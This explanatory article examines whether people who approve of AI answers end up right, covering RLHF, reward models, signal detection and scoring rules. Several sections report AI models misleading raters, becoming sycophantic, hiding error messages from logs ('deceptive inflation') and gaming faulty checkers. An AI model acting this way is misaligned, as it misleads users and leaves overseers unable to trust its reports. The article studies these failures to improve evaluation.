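# Do people end up right after reading AI answers they approve of? Human experiments on approval and accuracy

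## What is the difference between approving of an answer and being right after reading it?

Companies that build chat assistants on language models need a way to tell good answers from bad ones so they can improve the assistants. Most questions people ask have no answer key, so the companies have people judge the replies. A person might choose between two replies, rate one out of five stars, or mark it as right. Developers use these judgments to train models and to rank finished ones.

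A favourable verdict of any of these kinds is a form of approval. It records what a person thought of the answer, not whether they believe something true after reading it. Someone can be delighted with an explanation of a tax rule and still fill in the form wrongly. Reader accuracy is how often people hold or give the correct answer after reading a model's output, and measuring it requires a separate test.

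### From verdicts to training data

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses people's approval to train a model. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes it as a way to handle goals that nobody can write down precisely. He presents two short poems about an optimistic goldfish and asks which is better. People can choose between them, though no one could program a test for the better poem. Developers have used RLHF both for questions like this and for questions whose answers anyone can look up, such as who is president of the United States.

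The standard method comes from Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They worked at OpenAI, which later released ChatGPT, and started from GPT-3, a model that often failed to follow instructions. The team hired about 40 contractors. They first trained GPT-3 to imitate examples of the answers they wanted for some 13,000 prompts. Then, for each of about 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine outputs. Each ranking can be split into pairs, from six pairs for four outputs to 36 for nine. A pair, marked to show which output the contractor ranked higher, is called a preference label.

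The team next trained a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices. It takes a prompt and an output and returns a single number, r. The numbers get their meaning from comparisons. The predicted probability that a person prefers output A to output B is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If two outputs have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being picked. A lead of one point raises the chance to 73%, and a lead of two raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding ten points to every score would change nothing. A high reward means that people would probably pick the output over the usual alternatives, but not that the output is true.

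In the last step, the language model answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Ouyang and colleagues did this on about 31,000 prompts, using the reward model's scores in place of verdicts from the contractors. They also added a penalty for drifting too far from the model they had before this step, because training too hard on an imperfect score can produce poor answers that score high.

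The procedure ends when a contractor scores an answer. Nobody then uses the answer, and the procedure doesn't check what a reader concluded from it. Most of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers, so the contractors were usually judging answers to other people's questions and had to guess what those people wanted. Their scores also depended on their instructions, which put helpfulness to the user first during training but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. Even under the same instructions, contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

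RLHF is now one stage of training among several. Models first learn to follow instructions from example answers, then learn from preferences, and then, as Lambert describes, train on tasks such as mathematics where a program can check the result. Other language models also supply part of the feedback, sometimes by scoring a reply against a list of criteria written for that prompt. The balance between human and machine feedback in the latest models is unknown. Training on checkable tasks rewards correct outputs instead of approval, but a reader can still learn nothing from a correct output, such as a valid proof.

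### True sentences and a false belief

An answer is correct or incorrect regardless of what anyone thinks of it. Approval is a person's judgement of the answer, and reader accuracy is whether that person's own beliefs or answers are right after reading it. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) uses separate symbols for an output's true quality, the rating that a person short of time gives it, and the training reward that imitates that rating. Developers want true quality but optimise the training reward. In the paper's experiments, people accepted wrong answers more often after the model was trained this way. None of the three quantities measures what the reader believes afterwards, so that has to be measured separately.

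A reader can approve of an answer and still be wrong after reading it. In an invented example, Ana takes the 7.40 train to work twenty days a month and asks an assistant whether the Saver pass would save her money. It replies, "The Saver pass costs £120 a month. Twenty return tickets cost £180. The pass is the most popular ticket on your line." All three sentences are true. Ana concludes that she will save £60 a month and gives the reply five stars. But the reply left out that the pass is not valid before 9.30, so she would pay £120 for it and still have to buy £180 worth of tickets.

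If the assistant had also offered her a second reply, "Probably not. Check the hours when the pass is valid," she might well have preferred the first because it has figures. If an experimenter had asked her whether the first reply was correct, she could have checked both prices on the railway's website and said yes. She would have approved of the first reply both times, but if the experimenter had then asked whether the pass would lower her costs, she would have given the wrong answer.

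Marko makes the same journey at ten. He reads the same three sentences, draws the same conclusion, and is right. Reader accuracy therefore depends on the reader and the question as well as the text, so nobody can determine it from the output alone.

Each sentence in the reply to Ana was true, but the reply implied that the pass would save her money, which was false. Before running an experiment on such replies, researchers have to decide which answer counts as correct, independently of the participants. This answer is called the gold label. Here it would be "no, the pass would not cut her costs".

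The deliberate version is called paltering, which Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2017), in *Artful Paltering*, define as the active use of truthful statements to give a misleading impression. They distinguish it from lying and from staying silent about something relevant. Language models also produce text that is true but misleading. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, give an example from a model that mentioned an investment fund's strong past returns and omitted its high risks. Anthropic, in *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), asks its Claude models to be truthful, meaning that they sincerely assert only what they believe, and separately to be non-deceptive, which also rules out creating false impressions through technically true statements or selective emphasis.

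These definitions depend partly on intent, or something like it, but reader accuracy does not. Ana is equally wrong whether the assistant's omission was strategic or accidental, and an experiment that tests what she believes will detect her error in either case.

A reader can also disapprove of an answer and still end up right. They may spot the error in a wrong answer and come away with the right one, or they may resent a correct answer because it was unwelcome. And if Ana had already known about the half-past-nine rule, the assistant would deserve no credit for her being right at the end.

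### Liking, preferring and judging correct

"Approval" is a loose word for at least three different verdicts, and the differences matter whenever someone generalises from one experiment to another.

The loosest form of approval is satisfaction, which means that a person likes a reply or the whole conversation and clicks a thumbs-up or gives a high rating. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists whether answers are correct and whether users like them as separate considerations in choosing what to reward. The company had learned why this distinction matters in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, using thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as an additional reward signal. The small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it, but some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI relied on the users' response and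 released the update. Three days later it began withdrawing it because the model had become markedly sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions.

That is good evidence that user satisfaction can look high even when the developer, on reflection, thinks poorly of the model. It is weaker evidence about anything else, because OpenAI had combined several changes, suspected the clicks were only one contributor, and reported no test of what users came to believe.

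A preference compares two outputs, so people can sincerely prefer one even when both are wrong. Lambert points out that the chosen answer is often just better than the alternatives shown, in that it is clearer, safer, or less incorrect. Some interfaces ask people how strongly they prefer one output, on a scale of five or eight steps, but developers commonly keep only which output they preferred. A slight preference between two bad answers and a strong preference for a correct one can then produce the same label.

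The third verdict is the judgment that an output is correct. Unlike the other two, it can be mistaken, and a gold label will expose the error when a person marks a false answer as true. Wen and colleagues collected this verdict by asking participants how confident they were that an output was correct, from 0% to 100% in steps of 25, and counted anything above 50% as approval. In the reading task, each question had two possible answers, so accepting or rejecting the model's choice also showed which answer the participant believed. The same response therefore measures both approval, which is how often participants agree with the model, and reader accuracy, which is how often they agree with the gold label.

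Being satisfied with an answer, preferring it to another and judging it correct are different verdicts, and a result about one may not hold for the others. If a developer makes a model's replies friendlier and changes nothing else, satisfaction will probably rise and people will probably prefer the new replies, but judgments of correctness may not change, since the claims to check are the same. Someone choosing a favourite also has little reason to open the source and verify a date, because side-by-side comparisons seldom pay people for the effort. Wen and colleagues' participants, by contrast, earned more when their judgments were right. Ouyang and colleagues recorded rankings, quality ratings from 1 to 7, and yes-or-no marks for invented facts separately.

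People who say they value accuracy may still approve of answers for other reasons. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed 29,347 responses from a large public dataset, produced by 21 models and rated by 1,396 people in late 2023. Before rating anything, the participants scored how much various qualities mattered to them. Being factual and informative averaged 89 out of 100, almost level with being helpful and relevant, at the top. Yet among replies to the same prompt, the feature most strongly associated with a high rating was length, which the survey had not asked about. Replies one standard deviation longer were rated about 5.6 points higher on a 100-point scale, with the other measured features held equal.

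Participants also perceived longer replies as more factual and informative. This perception was almost unrelated to the density of numbers and capitalised words, the researchers' rough proxy for informative content. The analysis had no verified answers to compare the replies against, so the longer replies may really have contained more correct information, and the raters may have been right to reward them. But what people say they prioritise, how they perceive a reply and how they rate it seem to be three different measurements, and a high score for "factual" does not show that a reply is accurate.

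Approval may still be a good guide to reader accuracy much of the time. Ouyang and colleagues' contractors preferred the largest trained model to GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, and on tasks where answers should have used only a supplied text, the trained models made things up about half as often (21% against 41%). These results are encouraging, but contractors also judged whether answers were made up, so the second result is partly one kind of approval agreeing with another. If approval and reader accuracy usually rose together, developers could measure approval, which is cheaper, and use it in place of accuracy. Only experiments that record both can show when approval tracks reader accuracy and when it doesn't.

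## How can an experiment measure reader accuracy separately from approval?

Researchers have five main ways of measuring reader accuracy alongside approval, and each answers a somewhat different question.

### Five designs

The most direct design is to show people an output, ask whether it is correct and compare their verdicts with the gold label. Wen and colleagues did this with a model before and after RLHF. Each verdict measures both approval and accuracy, and the results show how well people can tell right outputs from wrong ones. However, people may look less hard for errors when nobody asks them to. A correct verdict may also not be enough, since someone who rejects a faulty program still needs a working one.

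Researchers can also have people use the output. In *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*, Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025) gave people a maths or trivia question and two step-by-step plans for solving it, both written by a language model. People picked the plan they expected to help more, then worked on the question with one of the two plans, chosen at random. If everyone had used their own pick, each plan would have been used only by people who preferred it, and the two groups might also have differed in skill. Random assignment lets researchers compare people who got the plan they preferred with people who got the other one. Researchers still can't see how the same person would have done with both plans, because anyone who has solved a question already knows the answer. The outcome also depends on how well people search and calculate, so a failure doesn't prove that the plan was wrong.

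Researchers can ask readers to rate an explanatory text and also quiz them on it. In *Are LLM-generated plain language summaries truly understandable?*, Guo, Sohn and colleagues (2025) did this with summaries of biomedical research, asking three multiple-choice questions about each. A quiz can identify readers who found the summary clear but missed its main result. It can't show whether the research itself was right, and three questions leave most of a summary untested. Guo and colleagues also asked for the ratings after the quiz, so people who had struggled with the questions may have rated the summary lower. That would make ratings seem to predict understanding better than they do when there is no quiz.

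Readers may also know the answer before they start. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) asked judges which of two statements was correct before and after they read a debate between two AI advisers. Each time, judges also rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Recording beliefs twice shows who changed their mind and in which direction. It doesn't show that the debate caused the change, since people sometimes switch answers just because they are asked again. Others may stick to their first answer because they have committed to it.

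People often can't tell whether advice was good until they have followed it. In *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), participants shopped with a chatbot's help and rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the item met their requirements, and everyone gave a second rating. A drop between the two suggests how much of the first rating rested on a false expectation. Both ratings still measure approval, so *RLHS* also scored the purchase itself. Participants who bought nothing learned nothing new before rating again, so their second rating could not reflect whether the chatbot had wrongly put them off a suitable item.

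### How approval can rise while accuracy falls

When people accept or reject outputs, three numbers determine the result. Let c be correctness, the share of outputs that are right. Let T be the true positive rate, the share of correct outputs that people accept, and F the false positive rate, the share of wrong outputs that they accept. People approve of an output when it is correct and they accept it, or when it is wrong and they accept it anyway:

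approval = cT + (1 − c)F

Their verdict is right when they accept a correct output or reject a wrong one:

accuracy = cT + (1 − c)(1 − F)

When readers accept more of the correct outputs, approval and accuracy rise by the same amount, but when they accept more of the wrong ones, approval rises by as much as accuracy falls.

Suppose a model is right half the time both before and after an update. The update raises the share of correct outputs that people accept (T) from 0.7 to 0.8, and the share of wrong outputs they accept (F) from 0.4 to 0.65. Out of 200 outputs, 100 are correct and 100 are wrong. Before the update, people accept 70 correct and 40 wrong outputs, so approval is 110 out of 200, or 55%. They are right about the 70 correct outputs they accept and the 60 wrong ones they reject, so accuracy is 130 out of 200, or 65%. After the update, they accept 80 correct and 65 wrong outputs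 and reject only 35 wrong ones, so approval rises to 72.5% and accuracy falls to 57.5%.

A developer who looked only at approval would think the update was a great success, but couldn't tell how accurate people were. People could also approve of 72.5% of outputs by accepting 95 of the 100 correct ones and 50 of the 100 wrong ones, in which case their accuracy would be 72.5% too.

The effect on accuracy also depends on what share of the outputs shown are wrong. In the example, people gain ten right verdicts for every 100 correct outputs and lose 25 for every 100 wrong ones, so accuracy rises only if more than about 71% of the outputs are correct. If 90% had been correct, the same changes in T and F would have raised accuracy from 69% to 75.5%. An experiment with half its outputs wrong can therefore reveal a weakness that would rarely matter with a very reliable model. People may also grow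 more suspicious if they keep seeing errors. Reporting T and F separately lets others calculate the result for a different mix of correct and wrong outputs.

Even F can mislead if two models make different mistakes. A better model may get all the easy questions right, so its few remaining errors are hard for people to spot. To avoid this, Wen and colleagues calculated the false positive rate only on questions that both versions of their model got wrong.

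### Poorer judgment or a readier yes?

F can rise because wrong outputs have become harder to tell from right ones, or because people have become more willing to say yes to any output. Signal detection theory, a framework used in psychology, measures these two causes separately. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, applied it to people looking for inaccurate and unfair AI outputs.

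The theory supposes that each output gives the reader some impression of how right it looks. Correct outputs look more right on average, but the two groups overlap, and the reader says yes to anything above a threshold. In the simplest version, impressions of both groups follow bell curves of equal width. The distance between the centres of the curves, in standard deviations, is d′ ("d-prime"), which measures discrimination. The position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them is the criterion. Researchers estimate both from T and F:

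d′ = z(T) − z(F)

criterion = −½ [z(T) + z(F)]

Here z turns a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A d′ of zero means people can't tell right from wrong outputs at all, and a negative criterion means they lean towards answering yes.

In the example, d′ falls from about 0.78 to 0.46, which means people have become worse at telling the outputs apart. The criterion falls from −0.14 to −0.61, which means they have also become more willing to accept them. The middle rows of the table show what would have happened if only one of these had changed.

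| | T | F | Approval | Accuracy | d′ | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 0.70 | 0.40 | 55% | 65% | 0.78 | −0.14 |
| Only discrimination falls | 0.64 | 0.46 | 55% | 59% | 0.46 | −0.14 |
| Only willingness to say yes rises | 0.84 | 0.59 | 72% | 63% | 0.78 | −0.61 |
| After the update | 0.80 | 0.65 | 72.5% | 57.5% | 0.46 | −0.61 |

Nearly all the extra approval comes from people being more willing to say yes, while most of the lost accuracy comes from their being worse at telling correct outputs from wrong ones. These problems need different remedies, because a warning that the model makes mistakes might make people less willing to say yes but wouldn't help them see which outputs are wrong.

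AI advice can make people more willing to say yes without detectably changing their accuracy. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) asked 290 people whether sets of 16 words contained a particular theme. Some worked alone and others had help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Neither overall accuracy nor d′, which measures how well people tell when the theme is present, differed significantly between the groups. But people who saw the AI's recommendation needed less evidence before saying the theme was there. Their criterion, the measure of this threshold, was lower by 0.19 with a bare recommendation and by 0.34 when the AI also gave an explanation. Benk and Miller call this a hidden bias, but it isn't obviously harmful, since people working alone were so reluctant to say yes that the recommendations moved the others closer to neutral.

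The same analysis can also show that an improvement is probably real. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026), participants learned to spot AI-generated images from 50 generated examples and only seven real ones, which could have taught them just to answer "AI" more often. But their ability to tell the two kinds of image apart (d′) rose by 0.36, while their tendency to favor one answer (the criterion) shifted by a statistically insignificant 0.12, so most of the improvement seems to have been real.

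If people answer on a scale, researchers can treat each step as a threshold, calculate the hit rate and false-alarm rate there, and plot one against the other as a curve. The area under the curve measures discrimination regardless of how freely people use the top of the scale. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect discrimination. *Objection Overruled! Lay People can Distinguish Large Language Models from Lawyers* (2024) uses this method to test whether people can tell who wrote a piece of legal advice. Average ratings would have mixed that ability with a general tendency to answer "lawyer".

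### What would people have answered anyway?

An accuracy of 57.5% could mean that the outputs helped people or harmed them, depending on how accurate the same people would have been with no output. Comparing two models shows which one leaves readers more accurate, but both could leave readers less accurate than they would be with no output.

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, reanalysed ten datasets in which people did tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer or spotting deepfakes, with and without AI advice. Suppose that a person alone is right with probability p and the AI with probability a. When the two disagree, the person adopts correct advice with probability H and wrong advice with probability W. Then

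accuracy with advice = pa + p(1 − a)(1 − W) + (1 − p)aH

The three terms cover cases where the person and the AI were both right from the start, where the person was right and ignored wrong advice, and where the person was wrong and took correct advice. The formula assumes that people keep an answer the AI agrees with, and that people and AI make mistakes independently. H and W differ from T and F in leaving out the cases where the person and the AI agreed.

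Across the datasets, people adopted correct advice in 34% of disagreements and rejected wrong advice in 80%. At those rates, a person who is right 70% of the time and an AI that is right 80% of the time would reach about 75% together. This would look like a success in an experiment that compared it only with the person's accuracy without the AI, though the person would have reached 80% by copying the AI every time.

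In some of the datasets, different people had worked with and without advice, so nobody had recorded a first answer to compare with the final one. Berger and colleagues used group averages to estimate how often people switched to the AI's answer. If 40% of the unaided group disagree with the AI about a case, and only 25% of the advised group do, then 15 of every 40 people who would probably have disagreed without advice seem to have followed it.

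Whether a text helps or harms also depends on what its readers already believe. An explanation might lead 40% of readers who start out wrong to the right answer and 20% of those who start out right to the wrong one. Accuracy would then rise from 50% to 60% if half the readers started out right, but fall from 90% to 76% if 90% did. Carro and colleagues aimed to have about half their judges start on each side so that they could observe both kinds of switch, but few real audiences are split so evenly.

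A group that starts out mostly wrong can seem to improve without learning anything. If 60 out of 100 people pick the wrong one of two options and everyone then guesses at random, about 50 will be right the second time, up from 40. Researchers can check for this by having a separate group answer twice without reading the text.

These comparisons are most convincing when researchers assign participants to conditions at random. Balepur and colleagues assigned the plans at random, but participants chose whether to write their own plan instead, and the researchers suspected that confident people were more likely to do so. The comparison between the two plans is therefore stronger evidence than the comparison between having a plan and having none.

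### Time, sources and pay

Wen and colleagues gave people three minutes to judge an answer about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (word fragments). Few people could read that much in the time, so participants had to search for the relevant part. They had ten minutes to judge a program and could run it on their own test cases. The gold labels for the reading questions came from people with no time limit. The experiment therefore measures the errors of hurried readers, which people with more time might catch. Hurried readers are still worth studying because the people who label training data are often in a hurry too.

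Access to sources changes what an experiment tests. People can check a quotation if they have the source passage, but otherwise they can only judge whether the answer seems plausible and coherent. Balepur and colleagues gave people a calculator for maths, a web search for trivia, and up to three minutes per question, so their results reflect how well people used those tools as well as how good the plans were.

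Pay affects how hard people try. In Wen and colleagues' reading task, a right verdict earned $3 and a wrong one $1.50. Their programming task also tied pay to stated confidence. At full confidence, a right verdict earned $9 and a wrong one $1. At 75% confidence, a right verdict earned $4 and a wrong one $2. An answer of 50% earned $2 either way. A participant with no idea whether a program worked could expect $5 on average by claiming certainty, but $2 by answering 50%. The researchers wanted to discourage noncommittal answers, and they warn readers not to treat the confidence figures as probabilities.

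A proper scoring rule removes the reward for bluffing, because people get their best expected score by stating the probability they actually believe. A common one is the Brier score. If someone gives probability p that an output is correct, and o is 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong, then

Brier score = (p − o)²

Readers state the probability that each answer is correct. Researchers take the squared difference between that probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't, and average it over all the answers. Lower scores are better. Someone who thinks an answer is 60% likely to be correct can expect a score of 0.24 by saying 60%, 0.25 by saying 50% and 0.40 by saying 100%. More generally, a person who believes the probability is q and states p can expect a score of q(1 − q) + (p − q)², which is lowest when p equals q.

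A low Brier score requires knowledge as well as honesty. A person who knows nothing and always says 50% scores 0.25, even if half the outputs are right and the person is therefore perfectly calibrated. Scoring 0 requires being always certain and always right. Because the score combines calibration with discrimination, it can also hide a change in how people decide, as it did for Benk and Miller.

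### When noise makes preferences look useless

People judging the same output disagree with one another, and Chen and colleagues point to research suggesting that some of their judgments also change from one occasion to the next. In Wen and colleagues' programming task, the correlation between different people's verdicts was 0.63, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. An automatic check that ran two simple tests on each program correlated with people's verdicts at 0.59, so it predicted a person's verdict nearly as well as another person's verdict did. Under standard assumptions, even a perfect predictor of people's average verdict would correlate with one person's verdict at only about 0.79, the square root of 0.63. This limit, set by the noise in individual verdicts, is called a noise ceiling.

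The outcome can be noisy too. If plan A leads 70% of people to the right answer, plan B leads 55%, and seven people try each, plan A will come out ahead 62% of the time. The plans will tie 18% of the time, and plan B will win the rest. If a tie counts as half a success, someone who always picked the better plan would agree with the observed winner in 72% of such pairs. Someone who picked the better plan 65% of the time would agree in about 56%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

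Balepur and colleagues had 4,388 attempts for 600 combinations of question and plan, or about seven each. The 72% ceiling doesn't apply to their study, because they got more information out of each attempt by using solving time as well as right answers and adjusting for people's skill. They found that preferences predicted the more helpful plan only slightly better than chance, but interpreting that result requires knowing how well a perfect predictor would have done. Researchers can estimate this by splitting the attempts at random and checking how often the same plan turns out more helpful in both halves.

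Noise is a weaker explanation for finding no benefit when researchers compare averages. If people pick the better plan 65% of the time in this example, those who receive their favourite will do 4.5 percentage points better on average than those who receive the other plan. Having few attempts per plan makes the estimate of this difference less certain but doesn't bias it towards zero. An experiment with enough people in total can therefore detect a useful preference even if it can't show which plan was better for any single question.

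### Single texts and whole systems

Ratings can also predict accuracy among readers of the same system without predicting which system's readers are more accurate. In a hypothetical experiment, readers rate summaries written by one of two systems and take a quiz. Readers who give the first system's summaries three, four or five stars score 60%, 65% and 70% respectively. For the second system, the scores are 50%, 55% and 60%. Within either system, an extra star goes with five more percentage points on the quiz. Both systems receive the same mix of ratings, averaging four stars, but the first system's readers score ten points higher on average.

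Ratings can track quiz scores from one item to the next but not from one system to another, because the two kinds of variation have different causes. A reader who is tired or finds the topic hard may both rate a summary lower and do worse on the quiz. But if one system tends to leave out a detail that the quiz asks about, readers may not know that anything is missing and so have no reason to lower their ratings. Guo and colleagues found this kind of pattern when they compared summaries written by people with summaries written by a model.

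Conversely, individual ratings may be too noisy to be informative about any one text, while averages over thousands of texts rank the systems correctly. The evidence needed therefore depends on the decision. Someone choosing between two assistants needs to know whether average approval tracks average accuracy. A developer collecting preference labels needs to know whether people prefer the more useful of two outputs for the same prompt. A correlation between ratings and quiz scores doesn't show this if it arises because easy topics get higher ratings and higher scores.

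## How do raters' errors pass into a model trained on their labels?

Wen and colleagues distinguish an answer's true quality, a person's rating of it and the reward model's score. Training uses only the score, so a rater's error reaches the language model only if the reward model has learned it.

If raters tend to believe answers that quote a source and rarely look the quotation up, they will mark some wrong answers as right. A reward model that predicts their verdicts well must therefore give higher scores to answers with quotations. The language model can then raise its score by quoting more, even if it invents the quotations. The developer sees no sign of a problem, because the reward model predicts the raters accurately and the language model earns a high reward. Wen and colleagues expected persuasive rhetoric to spread in the same way.

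A reward model also makes mistakes that people wouldn't make. Wen and colleagues point out that these do less harm, because people can recognise and reject the bad outputs that result. But people are likely to miss mistakes that the reward model learned from them.

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) searched a widely used training dataset for preferences that models might have copied from raters. When only one of two responses used list-style formatting, raters had chosen it 65.5% of the time. The models they tested preferred the formatted version in 89.5% of pairs rewritten to differ mainly in format. This gap may not mean that training amplified the raters' preference, because the rewritten pairs held other differences roughly equal, and people who judged them mostly agreed with the reward models. But when answers were vague or filled with jargon, the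 reward models' choices differed from the majority's more than half the time, so raters aren't responsible for all of a reward model's preferences.

### Turning choices into a reward

The formula that converts choices into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952. It also suits games, where a player's ability is fixed but each result is partly chance, as *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) explains. Each item has a hidden strength, p, which Lambert describes as showing through people's choices only noisily. The chance that a person picks A over B is

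P(A preferred to B) = p_A / (p_A + p_B)

Writing each strength as e^r turns this into the reward-model formula given earlier. It also works backwards:

r_A − r_B = ln(share choosing A / share choosing B)

If 75 out of 100 people choose A over B, A is three times as strong as B and scores ln 3, or about 1.1 points, higher.

The model assumes that each answer has a single strength, the same for every rater, and that people pick the weaker answer less often as the gap in strength widens. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) describes two ways people violate these assumptions. First, their preferences can be circular. Someone might prefer A to B because it is clearer, B to C because it is more detailed, and C to A because it is more accurate, and no set of scores can reproduce that. Second, raters differ from one another. If 60% want short answers and 40% want long ones, a single score per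 answer will reflect a mild preference for short answers that may not match any rater's view.

A developer who treats the fitted strength as quality also assumes that people's choices are noisy but centred on the truth, and this assumption matters more for reader accuracy. Suppose a correct answer is one point better than a wrong one, and a polished style makes any answer look 1.5 points better than it is. People will then choose a wrong polished answer over a right plain one in 62% of comparisons. The reward model will fit those choices perfectly by scoring the wrong answer half a point higher.

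### Two styles of answer

In an invented example of how raters' errors can affect readers, a model can answer questions in a plain or polished style, and readers judge whether each answer is correct.

| Style | Correct | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong | Approval | Reader accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 70% | 80% | 20% | 62% | 80% |
| Polished | 60% | 90% | 70% | 82% | 66% |

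Readers accept 82 of 100 polished answers, 54 of the 60 that are right and 28 of the 40 that are wrong. But they judge only 66 correctly, the 54 right answers they accept and the 12 wrong ones they reject.

The polished style scores 20 points higher on approval, so a developer who chooses by approval will pick it, even though it is wrong more often and leaves 14 more readers in every 100 with a false verdict.

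Preference labels lead to the same choice. Suppose raters see one answer in each style, choose the one they think is correct, and toss a coin if they accept both or neither. They will choose the polished answer 60% of the time, which gives it a lead of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 points.

Training can turn that modest lead into a near-total change of style. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses the ideal result of training with a penalty for drifting from the original model. Each answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability multiplied by e^(βr), where r is the reward and β measures how strongly training favours higher rewards. If the model starts out using each style half the time, and the reward depends only on style, the odds of a polished answer become 1.5 to the power β.

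| β | Polished answers | Correct | Approval | Reader accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 50% | 65% | 72% | 73% |
| 1 | 60% | 64% | 74% | 72% |
| 5 | 88% | 61% | 80% | 68% |
| 10 | 98% | 60% | 82% | 66% |

Raters favoured polished answers by 60 to 40, but a model trained on their labels gives polished answers 98% of the time. Approval rises at every step while reader accuracy falls.

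### Errors that cancel out and errors that don't

Collecting more labels corrects some rater errors, but not those that most raters share. Suppose each rater has an independent 30% chance of picking the worse of two answers by accident. The majority of 11 raters is wrong about 8% of the time, and the majority of 101 is almost never wrong. Now suppose the worse answer is more polished, and the polish misleads 60% of raters. The majority of 101 is then wrong about 98% of the time, so the extra labels make the developer more certain of the wrong answer.

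Developers rarely pay for 101 labels on one pair of answers. Instead, the reward model averages over labels from thousands of different pairs by learning what predicts raters' choices. Random mistakes shrink the gaps between scores but leave the better answers ahead. If mistakes are correlated with an answer's length or its use of quotations, however, the reward model can learn that pattern.

Raters who work separately can still make the same mistake. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that stressful working conditions may change what raters reward. If most raters shift in the same direction, averaging their labels won't remove the shift. Checking whether raters agree won't reveal it either, because raters who make the same mistake agree. This is a hypothesis, and the paper proposes ways to test it.

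Some evidence suggests that raters largely share the same tastes. When Chen and colleagues tried to predict people's choices, information about the individual rater improved accuracy by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of raters in general improved it by 1.11. However, they had a median of only six conversations per person, which made individual tastes hard to estimate. A shared taste isn't necessarily an error, but if it favours wrong answers, hiring more raters who share it won't remove that bias from the labels.

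In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested how the pattern of errors affects training by teaching small language models arithmetic with a deliberately faulty automatic checker. Moderate random errors slowed training but hardly changed the final result. But when the checker accepted any answer containing the word "python", a model learned to write code-like text around arbitrary numbers, and its accuracy fell almost to zero. When the accepted word was "Certainly", the model still reasoned mostly correctly but stopped improving too soon.

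Wrongly rejecting good answers did less damage than wrongly accepting bad ones. One checker rejected every correct answer written in English, and a model avoided this by answering in Chinese. A checker's initial error rate also did not predict how much damage it did. A checker that accepted near misses on only one side of the true number did more harm than one that accepted them on both sides, even though it accepted fewer wrong answers at first.

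Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, found the same broad pattern in a review of 58 studies. Under random error, the learning signal shrinks by a factor of

J = 1 − false positive rate − false negative rate

where the false negative rate is the share of correct answers that the checker rejects. If both rates are 20%, 60% of the signal remains. In one study they cite, a model rose from about 5% to 72% on a mathematics test even though the researchers had reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions. It reached 76% with accurate rewards. Another model collapsed when they reversed 30%, so even random error has its limits.

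These experiments used automatic checkers, which fail more predictably than people do. The results are good evidence that the pattern of errors can matter more than their number, but they can't show how often human raters have a weakness that a model can exploit.

### Raters who see only part of what happened

Sometimes raters are wrong because they can't see the relevant facts. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, describe an assistant that installs software while the rater reads only a log. The assistant can hide error messages, so if the log doesn't mention a program, the rater can't tell whether the assistant skipped it or failed to install it and hid the error. A rater who thinks hiding is unlikely will rate a failed installation higher if the error is hidden than if it is visible. Training on those ratings can teach the assistant to hide its errors.

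To analyse such cases, Lang and colleagues assume that the rater forms a belief about what happened and chooses by the Bradley-Terry formula, using the value they expect instead of the true value. Standard RLHF treats the choices as if the rater had seen everything. Even with unlimited comparisons, it then favours the assistant whose work looks best on average, which need not be the assistant whose work is best. The two are related by

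how good the work looks = how good it is + overrating − underrating

where the last two terms are the average amounts by which the rater overrates and underrates the work. Suppose training produces an assistant whose work looks better than the best assistant's but is actually worse. The rater must then be overrating its work more, underrating it less, or both.

Lang and colleagues call the increase in overrating "deceptive inflation", whether or not anything like intent is behind it. An assistant can also reduce underrating at the expense of the work, for example by filling the log with unwanted details to prove that it did the job. They call this "overjustification". They prove that an assistant that looks best without being best must show at least one of the two.

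The theorem assumes that the same events always produce the same log, and that the rater has fixed values and doesn't know how the assistant usually behaves. A rater who knew this behavior exactly and reasoned perfectly would judge the assistant's work correctly on average. Lang and colleagues consider their description of the rater optimistic, since real people choose less consistently. The theorem doesn't estimate how much worse the work will be, and it doesn't apply if the best-looking assistant really is the best.

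A developer who knew what raters believed could correct for some of their errors. In four small simulations, standard RLHF never found the best behaviour, while a version that accounted for the simulated rater's beliefs found it in three. In the fourth, the rater's choices didn't contain enough information to identify the best behaviour.

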